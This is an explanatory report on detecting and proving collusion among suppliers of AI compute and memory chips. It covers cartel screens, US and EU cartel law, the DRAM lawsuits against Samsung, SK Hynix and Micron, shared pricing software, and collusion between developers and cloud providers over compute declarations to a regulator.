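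Critics object that researchers mostly test screens on cartels that authorities have already caught, which may be the clumsier ones. Firms can also learn what a screen measures and set prices to evade it. In the earlier example, colluding clouds could alternate monthly between $2.41 and $2.81, which would keep the average price at $2.61 and give a coefficient of variation of 8.4%, almost the same as before. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, has discussed this kind of evasion. It makes collusion harder, because the firms have to coordinate the price changes and can less easily tell whether one of them is cheating. Software that recommends prices to several rivals could make that coordination much easier.

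The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on competition policy, supports screening as a complement to leniency. Its *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2009) list suspicious patterns, such as winners taking turns, but caution that these patterns don't prove collusion. For example, a firm may have been too busy to bid, as is common for a cloud with no spare chips. The guidelines tell officials who suspect bid rigging to keep all documents, contact the competition authority and avoid discussing their concerns with the bidders. For compute, the authority would then need contract and capacity data from several clouds. It could request them as part of a general market study to avoid alerting suspected suppliers, who might otherwise destroy their messages.

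## Proving an agreement: documents, conduct and the law

A screen can show that suppliers' prices behaved like a cartel's, but a court or competition authority has to find that the suppliers agreed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that restrict competition.

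The memory chip industry shows how hard it can be to prove an agreement. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI accelerators, also dominate conventional DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. They have been involved in one proven cartel, one failed lawsuit and another lawsuit that is still going on.

### What counts as an agreement

An agreement under the Sherman Act can be unwritten and even unspoken. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the US Supreme Court required a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between rivals on prices, output, customers or bids is illegal per se, meaning the firms can't defend it by arguing that it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. The Justice Department can prosecute the per se offences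 as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

The European idea of a concerted practice is looser and covers firms that knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never settle on a plan. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough. The court also presumes that a firm takes a rival's confidential plans into account if it receives them and stays in the market. Two cloud providers that told each other their GPU prices for next quarter could therefore break Article 101 through the exchange alone. An American court would more often treat the exchange as evidence of a price agreement, or ask what effect it had on competition. The European Commission can fine each firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

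### Why parallel conduct is lawful

Suppose three cloud providers each rent out 10,000 GPUs at $3.00 an hour and have another 2,000 idle. Running a GPU costs $0.20 an hour, and every extra 1,000 GPUs on the market lowers the price by $0.10.

| Decision | Price per GPU-hour | Each releasing provider's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases idle chips | $3.00 | $28,000 |
| One provider releases 2,000 | $2.80 | $31,200 |
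| All three release 2,000 | $2.40 | $26,400 |

A provider gains $3,200 an hour if it alone releases its chips but loses $1,600 an hour if the others release theirs too. If it expects them to respond quickly, it will hold its chips back, and so will they. Each provider decides this by watching its rivals, without any promise between them, but customers still pay the same price as they would under a cartel. Economists call this interdependence or tacit collusion, and neither Section 1 nor Article 101 prohibits it by itself.

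Judges have a practical reason for tolerating parallel conduct when there is no agreement. A court can order firms to stop meeting or exchanging price lists, but it can't sensibly order a firm to ignore what its competitors do. Critics object that American courts have taken this tolerance too far by assuming that firms in a concentrated market have no need to conspire. Having fewer firms also makes it easier for them to reach an explicit agreement and to notice when one of them breaks it.

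EU law is similar. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. The court's own experts found that market structure could explain the pulp producers' similar prices, and the court annulled most of the Commission's decision.

### Plus factors and the stages of a lawsuit

Without a confession or a written deal, an American plaintiff relies on plus factors, which are facts beyond parallel conduct that make an agreement more likely than independent action. The most persuasive is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals joined in. In the cloud example, holding back idle chips can make sense for a provider without an agreement, given its rivals' likely response, so a plaintiff needs a decision that is riskier or harder to reverse. For example, a provider that sold its spare GPUs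 abroad during a shortage would be taking a much bigger risk that its rivals wouldn't hold back supply too than one that left its GPUs switched off.

How much the plus factors have to prove depends on how far the case has gone.

| Stage of a US case | What the plaintiff or prosecutor needs |
|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Alleged facts that make an agreement plausible |
| Summary judgment | Evidence that tends to exclude independent action |
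| Civil trial | An agreement more likely than not |
| Criminal trial | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

A case can pass the first stage but fail the second. In 2010 a federal appeals court let customers sue four American mobile carriers that had all raised the price of text messages. In 2015, after the customers had reviewed the carriers' documents, the same court ruled against them in *In re Text Messaging*. Their best document was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise collusive. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote both opinions, did not think the email showed that the carriers had agreed on anything.

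A related problem arises when companies act alike because a shared business partner pressed them to. In *In re Musical Instruments* (Bea, 2015), a large retailer had pressed several guitar makers to set minimum advertised prices, and each gave in. The court would not infer that the makers had agreed with one another, because each had its own reason to keep an important customer happy. By the same reasoning, if Nvidia pressed every GPU cloud to adopt the same rental terms, the similar contracts would be weak evidence of a deal among the clouds, though a court could still examine each cloud's agreement with Nvidia under the rule of reason.

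### Getting the evidence

| Evidence | How an authority or plaintiff gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A member's account of the cartel | Leniency application | The applicant may exaggerate its rivals' part |
| Emails and chat messages | Dawn raid, search warrant, court-ordered disclosure | Staff delete them or use private phones |
| Notes, calendars and travel records | The same | Rivals also meet for lawful reasons |
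| Data that competitors exchanged | Requests to the firms and to any intermediary | Some exchanges are lawful |
| Internal forecasts and board papers | Information request, subpoena, disclosure | Lawyers may have reviewed the wording |
| Market conduct and other plus factors | Public statements, sales and capacity records | Interdependence may explain them |

Authorities usually uncover secret cartels through **leniency** programmes. The US Justice Department grants immunity to only one company per conspiracy, and since 2022 it has required applicants to report promptly after discovering the offence. The European Commission gives full immunity to the first firm to provide sufficient evidence and reduces later applicants' fines by up to half.

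Because only the first cartel member to confess gets immunity, each member has reason to fear that another will confess before it does. Suppose a firm faces a $200 million fine and thinks there is a 20% chance that the authorities will find the cartel unaided. Its expected fine is $40 million, which it may accept as a cost of doing business. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that another member will confess first, its chance of a fine rises to 60% and its expected fine to $120 million. Customers can still sue a firm that has immunity, but in the United States, if the firm cooperates with the plaintiffs, it pays them only their actual damages instead of three times as much.

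In a dawn raid, officials arrive unannounced, copy files and devices, question staff and seal rooms overnight. The Commission can do this at business premises on its own authority but needs a national court's permission to search a home. American investigators need a judge's warrant for a search, though a grand jury can demand documents by subpoena. Staff can easily delete messages even during a raid. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

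Private plaintiffs in the United States get documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery is so expensive that defendants often face pressure to settle once a court declines to dismiss the case. European courts can also order disclosure, but not of the statements firms make in leniency applications, because few firms would confess if their customers could use the confession against them.

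The data firms exchange deserve as much attention as their messages. An industry average can reveal individual prices when few firms contribute. If three cloud providers of equal size learn that their average price is $2.60, the one charging $2.50 knows that the other two average $2.65. Until 2023, US agencies generally did not object to exchanges run by a third party if the data were over three months old and came from at least five firms, none accounting for more than a quarter of the total. They have since withdrawn that guidance, but the three memory makers would have been too few to meet it anyway.

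### The memory cartel of 1998 to 2002

The first DRAM case had the kind of evidence plaintiffs usually lack. Several manufacturers had coordinated the prices they quoted to large computer makers, and Micron cooperated in return for immunity. Four other companies pleaded guilty in the United States. Samsung paid $300 million and Hynix (now SK Hynix) paid $185 million, according to Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026). Some executives went to prison. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022) reports that buyers separately won a $345 million settlement in 2006.

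The European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million in 2010 and gave Micron full immunity. The Commission found that the firms had coordinated mostly in pairs, by exchanging confidential information. An investigator who had looked only for meetings of the whole group would have missed much of the coordination.

The case also shows why authorities want original documents. A Micron sales manager pleaded guilty to obstructing the American investigation after altering handwritten notes about competitors' prices. The notes mattered because a dated record of a rival's next quote is hard to explain as something a salesperson learned by watching the market.

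### The lawsuit over 2016 to 2018

A second group of buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in 2018, alleging that the companies had limited supply between 2016 and 2018 to raise prices. The buyers offered eight plus factors but had no insider and no record of an agreement. The district court dismissed the suit in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed the dismissal in March 2022. O'Melveny's *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) reports that the court refused to rehear the case that May.

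The judges considered the eight factors separately and together, and concluded that lawful, uncoordinated behaviour in a concentrated industry was the more likely explanation. DRAM makers sell nearly interchangeable products and can follow one another's output through public announcements, so a firm that saw a rival slow its expansion could profitably do the same. The ruling doesn't establish that the companies acted independently. The plaintiffs never reached discovery, so nobody outside the companies saw the internal documents.

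### Garciaguirre v. Samsung

Fourteen consumers and three small computer businesses filed a new suit, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, on 25 June 2026. They bought devices containing conventional DRAM and allege that the same three companies have conspired to restrict its supply since October 2022. Their complaint is about the price of conventional DRAM, not HBM. HBM is relevant because the companies moved production capacity to it, which the plaintiffs say left the rest of the market short of supply.

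In September the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* (Varona, 2026). Judge Noël Wise refused on 14 November. The companies had used a line from Posner about competitors in concentrated markets watching each other like hawks. *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes Wise's reply in her order that the alleged conduct was closer to "hawks flying in formation", which hawks don't ordinarily do.

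In the order (docket entry 68), Wise decided only that the allegations are plausible and did not find that the companies had colluded. Nobody has proved any of the allegations.

| | Suit over 2016–2018 | *Garciaguirre* |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct alleged | Restricted production | Production cuts, a shift to HBM, the end of older products and a failure to expand |
| Who moved first | Consistent with following a market leader | SK Hynix and Micron, the smaller firms, then Samsung |
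| Ease of reversal | Rivals could adjust as they watched one another | Product lines closed, equipment retired |
| Court's view | Independent conduct more likely | Agreement plausible |
| Access to internal documents | None, because the case ended first | Discovery can begin |

The order of the cuts matters because a small firm that cuts production takes a larger risk. If the others keep producing, it loses sales and barely raises the market price. A market leader has more influence on the price, and by cutting first it can show the others what it wants without speaking to them. SK Hynix and Micron announced their cuts about three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed in 2023. But these firms don't divide clearly into a leader and small rivals. By the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 33.2% of DRAM revenue, slightly more than Samsung's 32.6%, and Micron had 25.7%.

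Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,825, which counts as highly concentrated by US standards. Wise treated the concentration as neutral because it makes a conspiracy easier to run but also makes similar behaviour more likely without one.

The plaintiffs cite a price rise of 697%, which would make prices nearly eight times as high, but reports differ on how long the rise took. *Buyers Defend DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Chipmakers* (Perlman, 2026) puts it at nearly 700% over three years, whereas Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026) gives 18 months for the same figure. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint also cites a 171.8% rise in the year to the third quarter of 2025. An expert comparing these numbers would first have to establish which products and dates each one covers.

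### Testing the allegations

Freedom Bunker's article, reposted from the financial blog ZeroHedge, goes through the order factor by factor. The article is partisan and jokey, so anyone building a case on it should read the order itself. The table compares the article's account of the judge's reasoning with the innocent explanations and lists records that would help decide between them.

| Allegation | Judge's treatment | Innocent explanation | Records to seek |
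|---|---|---|---|
| Production cuts from late 2022 | Risky for the firms that moved first | A severe fall in demand | Forecasts written before each cut |
| Shift of capacity to HBM | Proves nothing by itself | HBM earned higher profits | Profit comparisons by product |
| End of mainstream DDR4 within one quarter of 2025 | Not adequately explained | An ageing product and Chinese competition | First drafts of each exit plan |
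| No meaningful expansion despite high prices | Supports the claim, because capacity is hard to reverse | Factories take years to build | Rejected investment proposals |
| Long contracts for HBM but not conventional DRAM | Supports the claim | Each firm put its best customers first | Correspondence with buyers who were refused |
| Near-identical questions to customers in January 2026 | Strongly supports the claim | An effort to stop hoarding and resale | Drafts, with their authors and sources |
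| Investor calls and trade conferences | No weight | Ordinary business | Notes of private conversations |

Wise also set aside the claim that the companies had abandoned DDR3, an older type of memory, together, since Micron kept making it.

The companies argue that each acted in its own interest and that firms under the same market pressures will make similar choices. A July analysis by Tom's Hardware supports part of this. The 2022 cuts came during the industry's worst downturn in more than a decade, and each company had good reason to seek Nvidia's HBM orders.

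Their explanation for dropping DDR4 is more doubtful. The companies point to growing Chinese DDR4 production, but the plaintiffs answer that Chinese makers had at most about 5% of world DRAM capacity. unwire.hk's *三星、SK 海力士、美光被控聯手操縱記憶體價格 辯稱中國廠商擴產帶來競爭壓力* (2026) also reports that CXMT, a leading Chinese maker, told the Shanghai stock exchange it had stopped making its own DDR4 products at the end of 2024, months before the three companies announced their exits. Other Chinese makers could still have been expanding. A simpler argument for the companies is that DDR4 was near the end of its life and their money was better spent on DDR5 and HBM.

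The three companies' DDR4 lines were ageing together and competing for factory space with the same newer products, so the companies were much more likely to exit in the same quarter without coordinating than if each had picked its date at random. Three independent, random picks from a three-year period would fall in the same quarter with a probability of only 1 in 144. The first drafts of the exit plans would be better evidence than the announcements. A plan that Micron wrote before it could have known of Samsung's exit would help the defence, while one that mentioned Samsung's exit date before Samsung announced it would be very damaging.

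The failure to build new capacity is hard to judge from outside. A factory takes years to build, and Goldman Sachs' analysts expected little new supply before 2028, according to Freedom Bunker. That explains why companies could not expand quickly in 2026, but not why they did not start earlier. The allegation that suppliers refused long contracts for conventional memory mainly concerns Samsung and SK Hynix. Micron can cite the 16 long-term supply agreements it announced in June 2026, which cover data-centre, consumer and car-industry customers.

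Wise gave particular weight to the questions the three companies began asking their customers in January 2026. Demand for AI chips may explain why each company wanted to vet its buyers, but it doesn't obviously explain why they chose nearly the same words, though a common adviser or an industry template might. A regulator that wants cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks should therefore write the questionnaire itself. If the providers drew up a common form in private, they would have an opportunity to collude, and the form would look suspicious later.

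Wise also counted the old cartel against the companies, rejecting the argument that conduct from 1998 to 2002 was too remote to matter. The earlier guilty pleas suggest that the firms know how to coordinate, but they are weak evidence that the firms did so twenty years later under different managers. The plaintiffs still need evidence from that later period. An earlier TrendForce report on the suit suggests this could be exchanged price or production data, or industry meetings that the companies used to align their plans. If the case reaches summary judgment with only a suspicious pattern, it could fail as the text-message case did.

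Wise gave the companies until 7 December 2026 to answer the complaint and set the first case-management conference for 12 January 2027. An answer admits or denies each allegation, so it will narrow the dispute but won't settle whether there was an agreement. The internal forecasts, exit plans and drafts of the customer questions would come later, in discovery.

### Documents that show an agreement on output

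An agreement to restrict supply can leave clearer traces than the plaintiffs in *Garciaguirre* have so far alleged. In 2026 US prosecutors charged container makers over an alleged agreement to limit output, relying on documents that they say describe it. The prosecutors would still have to prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt at trial.

The firms in such an agreement have to choose a limit on output, divide it up and check that nobody exceeds it, because each firm would like to produce more while the others produce less. An investigator can therefore look for production quotas, permitted operating hours, reports of each firm's output to the others, and penalties for exceeding a quota. For GPU clouds, the equivalent might be a spreadsheet of each firm's share of new clusters, or a monthly exchange of figures for unsold chips. A cloud's internal forecast of its rivals' capacity would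 be ordinary market research if it came from satellite images and public accounts, but the cloud would have to explain how it got a rival's exact figures for the coming month.

### When the agreement runs through software

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared pricing tool, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The software company is the hub, and its contracts with competing customers are the spokes. To prove a price-fixing agreement among the customers, a plaintiff must usually also show a rim, which is an understanding that connects the customers to one another.

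RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the leading American example. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to all of them. In January 2025 the department added several landlords as defendants, including Willow Bridge, a large property manager. Its theory of liability therefore covers the firms that use the software as well as the one that sells it.

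RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement would bar its software from using competitors' private data less than 12 months old and require RealPage to remove or change features that discouraged price cuts. The time limit would be drastic in the market for AI compute, because GPU rental prices can double within weeks and a cloud provider could learn little about a rival's current prices from a year-old contract.

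Federal appeals courts disagree about how far Section 1 reaches. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their claim. Each hotel had chosen to license the software and could reject its recommendations, and the guests did not argue on appeal that it passed confidential information between hotels. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, disagrees with the Ninth about shared pricing software. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, the outcome of a case may depend on where the plaintiffs can file it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are based in the Ninth Circuit, and CoreWeave is based in the Third.

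Even the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not give general permission for pricing tools. A tool that studies public list prices is like a well-informed employee, but one that uses each customer's secret discounts to advise that customer's rivals is more like a consultant who works for every firm in the market and repeats what each has told him. The hotels' freedom to reject the recommendations is also a weaker defence than it may seem, since a cartel member can ignore the agreed price too.

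State law can be stricter. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits pressuring another firm to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The same law makes complaints under California's antitrust statute easier to bring, because the plaintiff doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

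In Europe, the leading case is *Eturas* (2016), about a Lithuanian booking system used by many travel agencies. Its administrator sent the agencies a message saying the system would cap their discounts at 3%, and then applied the cap. The Court of Justice held that a national court may presume an agency took part in the collusion if the agency knew of the message and did not object, for example by distancing itself publicly or reporting the cap to the authorities. The court had already held, in *AC-Treuhand* (2015), that a consultancy that helps organise a cartel can be liable even if it doesn't compete in the market. A software vendor could be liable for the same reason.

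### One pricing tool for several clouds

Suppose five GPU clouds upload their contract prices, renewal dates and unsold capacity to the same pricing tool every night. One of them charges $2.60 an hour and is considering a rise to $2.90. Without the tool, its managers would worry about losing customers to a cheaper rival. The tool's data show that the other four have almost nothing left to rent, so it recommends $2.90. The next night it makes a similar recommendation to a second cloud, partly because the first has raised its price, although nobody at the five companies has spoken to a competitor.

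If the clouds knew that their rivals were supplying the same kind of private data and receiving recommendations based on it, a plaintiff could argue that each had joined a common scheme by taking part. The defence would say that each cloud bought a useful product and made its own decisions. Marketing material can undermine this defence, especially if the vendor promised that the tool would help the whole industry avoid price wars. A feature that accepts recommendations automatically, or makes staff justify every price below the recommended one, can also undermine it.

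The vendor's records are likely to be better evidence than messages between the clouds. An investigator should request:

- the contracts, and any term that requires customers to supply private data or follow recommendations
- a list of the data fields from each cloud, with the age of the data and the recommendations they influence
- the log of recommendations, showing which ones each cloud accepted or changed
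- the code and settings for price floors, automatic acceptance and limits on discounts
- sales presentations, and messages in which customers discuss who else uses the tool

The vendor can also re-run old recommendations without the rivals' private data. If the tool still suggests about $2.90, the shared data probably made little difference to that price. If it suggests $2.65, the data raised the recommendation by $0.25 per GPU-hour. Customers would then have paid $2.5 million more on 10 million GPU-hours, if the cloud would otherwise have followed the lower recommendation. This test measures only the effect of pooling the data, so the plaintiff would still need the contracts and messages to show that the clouds understood what they had joined.

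A cloud provider that wants pricing software can avoid most of this risk by choosing a tool that uses only the provider's own records and public information. If the vendor also serves the provider's competitors, the contract should require the vendor to keep each customer's data separate and let an outside auditor verify this.

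## Detecting collusion over what is reported to the regulator

Firms can also collude over the figures they give a regulator. A developer and its cloud provider might agree on a false figure for a compute declaration. Several cloud providers might also agree to report less information than they could, or to measure compute loosely, so that none of them gives the regulator a precise figure. Cartel law may not cover the first kind of deal, which is mainly a fraud on the regulator. It can apply to the second because the providers are rivals, even if they never discuss prices.

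No case of collusion over reported AI compute is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the AI Office has not yet publicly challenged a compute figure. The nearest litigation concerns prices and output. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint*, a proposed class action, alleges that the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is anticompetitive. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* reports that the two companies have asked a court to dismiss claims that they restricted OpenAI's output and set a price floor for ChatGPT products.

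### Who could gain

Some of the largest developers buy compute from companies that own part of them. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 24% at the end of September 2026, down from about 27% a year earlier. In the quarter ending that month, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic after its November share sale, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the sums Anthropic has promised to spend with each.

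| Developer | Supplier | Supplier's stake | Compute business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 24% | Extra $250 billion commitment, made in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7%, non-voting | At least $110 billion over 7 to 10 years |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7%, non-voting | About $114.5 billion over 7 to 10 years |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Their own data centres | Same company | Internal |

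Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them a large financial interest but little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two stakes were worth over $300 billion at the $83 offer price.

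Even so, a supplier's share of the savings from a false declaration would give it little reason to collude. If hiding a model's true size saved a developer €20 million, a supplier that owned 14.7% of the developer would gain about €2.9 million. It could lose far more by exposing the lie, because the customer might leave and its stake might lose value. Asianet Newsable calculates that every $1 fall in Anthropic's share price costs Amazon about $1.9 billion. A supplier is therefore more likely to notice a false figure and keep quiet than to help produce one.

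The best-known pairs of developers and cloud providers also have little reason to lie under current thresholds. A developer whose model is several times over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP can't escape its duties by underreporting its compute by a quarter. A smaller developer training close to the threshold, on the cloud of a provider that has invested in it, has more reason to lie, and outsiders usually know much less about such deals.

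Financing contracts can hide the usual traces of a purchase. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which an Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from the chip company Broadcom, and Anthropic covers the rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. An investigator who followed only cash payments would miss that equipment. The public copies also redact prices per chip pod and the capacity units that unlock some of Amazon's funding, so outsiders can't convert the dollar amounts into GPU-hours. A regulator should ask for the full versions. Where a supplier's funding depends on how many chips arrive, its delivery records are useful evidence, because understating deliveries could delay that funding.

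When a developer runs its own data centres, there is no second firm to collude with. The US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are legally incapable of conspiring with each other. An investigator would have to treat matching false records from Google's cloud and Google's AI laboratory as one company's false report.

### The price of a supplier's silence

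Jean Tirole modelled this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's true situation, and can hide the proof but can't forge it. If the agent gains from the proof being hidden, it will pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor more to hand over the proof, or by reducing what the agent gains when it is hidden. Either way, supervision costs more than it would with an honest supervisor.

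In a compute declaration, the regulator is the principal, the cloud provider is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. The AI Office pays the cloud provider nothing, while the developer may be the provider's largest customer.

One solution is to pay the cloud a reward R whenever its report contradicts the developer's and proves correct. Let G be what the developer saves by reporting a false figure, P the fine for doing so, and k the share of a secret payment that reaches the cloud after the cost of concealing it. A developer facing exposure would pay up to G + P for silence. The cloud would receive at most k(G + P) of this, so R has to be higher than that amount.

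It can't be too high, however, or the two firms could stage a violation. The developer would file a false figure on purpose, the cloud would expose it and collect the reward, and then secretly repay the fine, which would cost it P ÷ k. The scheme works only if:

k(G + P) < R < P ÷ k

With a saving of €20 million and a fine of €30 million, the reward must be between €25 million and €60 million if half of each secret payment is lost. If only a tenth is lost, the reward would have to be both above €45 million and below €33 million, which is impossible. If nothing is lost (k = 1), no reward works, whatever the fine.

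Clouds and developers are probably close to that case. They already exchange billions of dollars under confidential contracts, and a $50 million discount would be less than 0.05% of a $110 billion commitment. Raising only the developer's fine has a limited effect, because it also raises what the developer will pay the cloud for silence. The regulator needs some chance of discovering the truth without help from either firm, and it needs to penalize the cloud when it does.

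### Auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when a regulator adds such a chance. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

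The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system. They also chose each of these plants' auditors at random, so the plants couldn't pick their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

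Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful only under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

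The researchers introduced the main changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A regulator also can't assign clouds to developers at random, but it can choose who audits the cloud's records, pay that auditor from a levy on developers, and have someone else repeat part of the audit. Timing is harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could return to a chimney a few weeks later. A compute auditor has to take readings during the training run or re-run parts of it from saved checkpoints.

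Suppose the auditor independently measures one month in ten, chosen at random. A cloud that falsified its report every month for a year would have a 72% chance of being checked at least once, but one that falsified a single month would have only a 10% chance of being checked that month. The auditor should therefore check months with large training jobs more often.

### LIBOR and the limits of screens

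LIBOR was an interest rate that determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. For most of the relevant period, 16 banks each submitted a daily estimate, on working days, of what it would cost them to borrow dollars. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. Traders at several banks asked their own bank, and sometimes other banks, to submit figures that would benefit their positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures to look healthier.

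Dropping the highest and lowest submissions limited the effect of false ones but didn't eliminate it. Suppose 16 submissions run from 2.50% to 2.65% in steps of 0.01, so the middle eight average 2.575%. If the bank at 2.61% submits 2.45% instead, the calculation discards its figure, but another bank's lower figure moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 2.565%. If the four banks from 2.58% to 2.61% all submit 2.45%, the average falls to 2.535%. One hundredth of a percentage point on a $10 billion position is worth $250,000 over three months.

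Screening gave an early warning about Libor in May 2008, when the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debt and reported that several looked too low. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues made more thorough comparisons in *Libor Manipulation?* (2012). They found questionable patterns in individual submissions, but on the whole their evidence didn't point to effective manipulation of the rate's level. In June 2012 Barclays admitted misconduct and settled with American and British authorities for about £290 million. Shifts of a hundredth of a percentage point are easy to miss in a crisis, when honest submissions also fluctuate.

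Investigators built the cases on messages and confessions. When the European Commission fined banks €1.7 billion in 2013 over the yen and euro rates, UBS avoided a fine of about €2.5 billion because it had been the first to report the yen cartels.

Prosecutors later had trouble proving that submissions were false. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government hadn't shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. The Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates could make false reports similarly hard to prove. If a developer and its cloud provider agree to use the lowest defensible value for every uncertain input, each value may survive scrutiny. The regulator should require a best estimate, with the range stated separately, and ask for the drafts in which staff considered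 other values.

### An agreement to do the minimum

Suppliers could also collude without reporting any false numbers. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The cars sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies discussed tank sizes, the distance a car could travel between refills, and average AdBlue consumption. They reached an understanding that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision to rest only on limits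 to technical development.

The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, telling the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, set quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. By analogy, cloud providers could probably agree on a common definition of a GPU-hour. An agreement not to keep logs for more than 90 days, or not to switch on counters already in their chips, would look much more like the car makers' deal.

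A later case was closer to collusion over reporting. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car makers and their trade association €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, the firms had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled.

An investigator looking for this sort of agreement among clouds should compare what each could measure with what it reports. Several clouds dropping a useful measurement in the same month is suspicious, especially if one of them had been planning to improve it. Repeat measurements also help. If five clouds' errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all five would under-report only about 3% of the time. A bug in a shared monitoring product could also make all five under-report, so the investigator should check the software first.

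### Comparing paired reports

An honest developer and an honest cloud measure the same run in different ways, so their figures should differ. If the developer's job logs and the cloud's usage records each have an independent error of 5%, their monthly totals would typically differ by √(5² + 5²), or about 7%. A single month in which they differ by less than 0.5% is weak evidence of collusion, because that happens by chance about 6% of the time, but twelve such months would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent.

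To test a whole year, the investigator squares the 12 percentage differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result would be below 3.9% for only 1% of honest pairs, assuming the two firms' errors are independent. If both firms copy their totals from the same billing feed, their errors are correlated, and their totals would be expected to agree closely even without collusion.

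The table applies the same reasoning to other patterns. The frequencies are illustrative and assume that the two firms prepared their reports separately.

| Pattern | Frequency in honest pairs | Innocent explanation | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical difference below 3.9% over 12 months | 1% | Both used the same billing feed | Raw logs from each firm |
| Same last two digits in at least 2 of 12 monthly totals | 0.6% | The same software rounded both | Export settings and file histories |
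| Each firm revises once a year, within two working days of the other | 2% | The cloud told customers about a billing error | The notice sent to other customers |
| At least 9 of 10 corrections move the cloud's figure towards the declaration | 1% | The firms compared records and fixed real errors | Earlier versions and a separate measurement |

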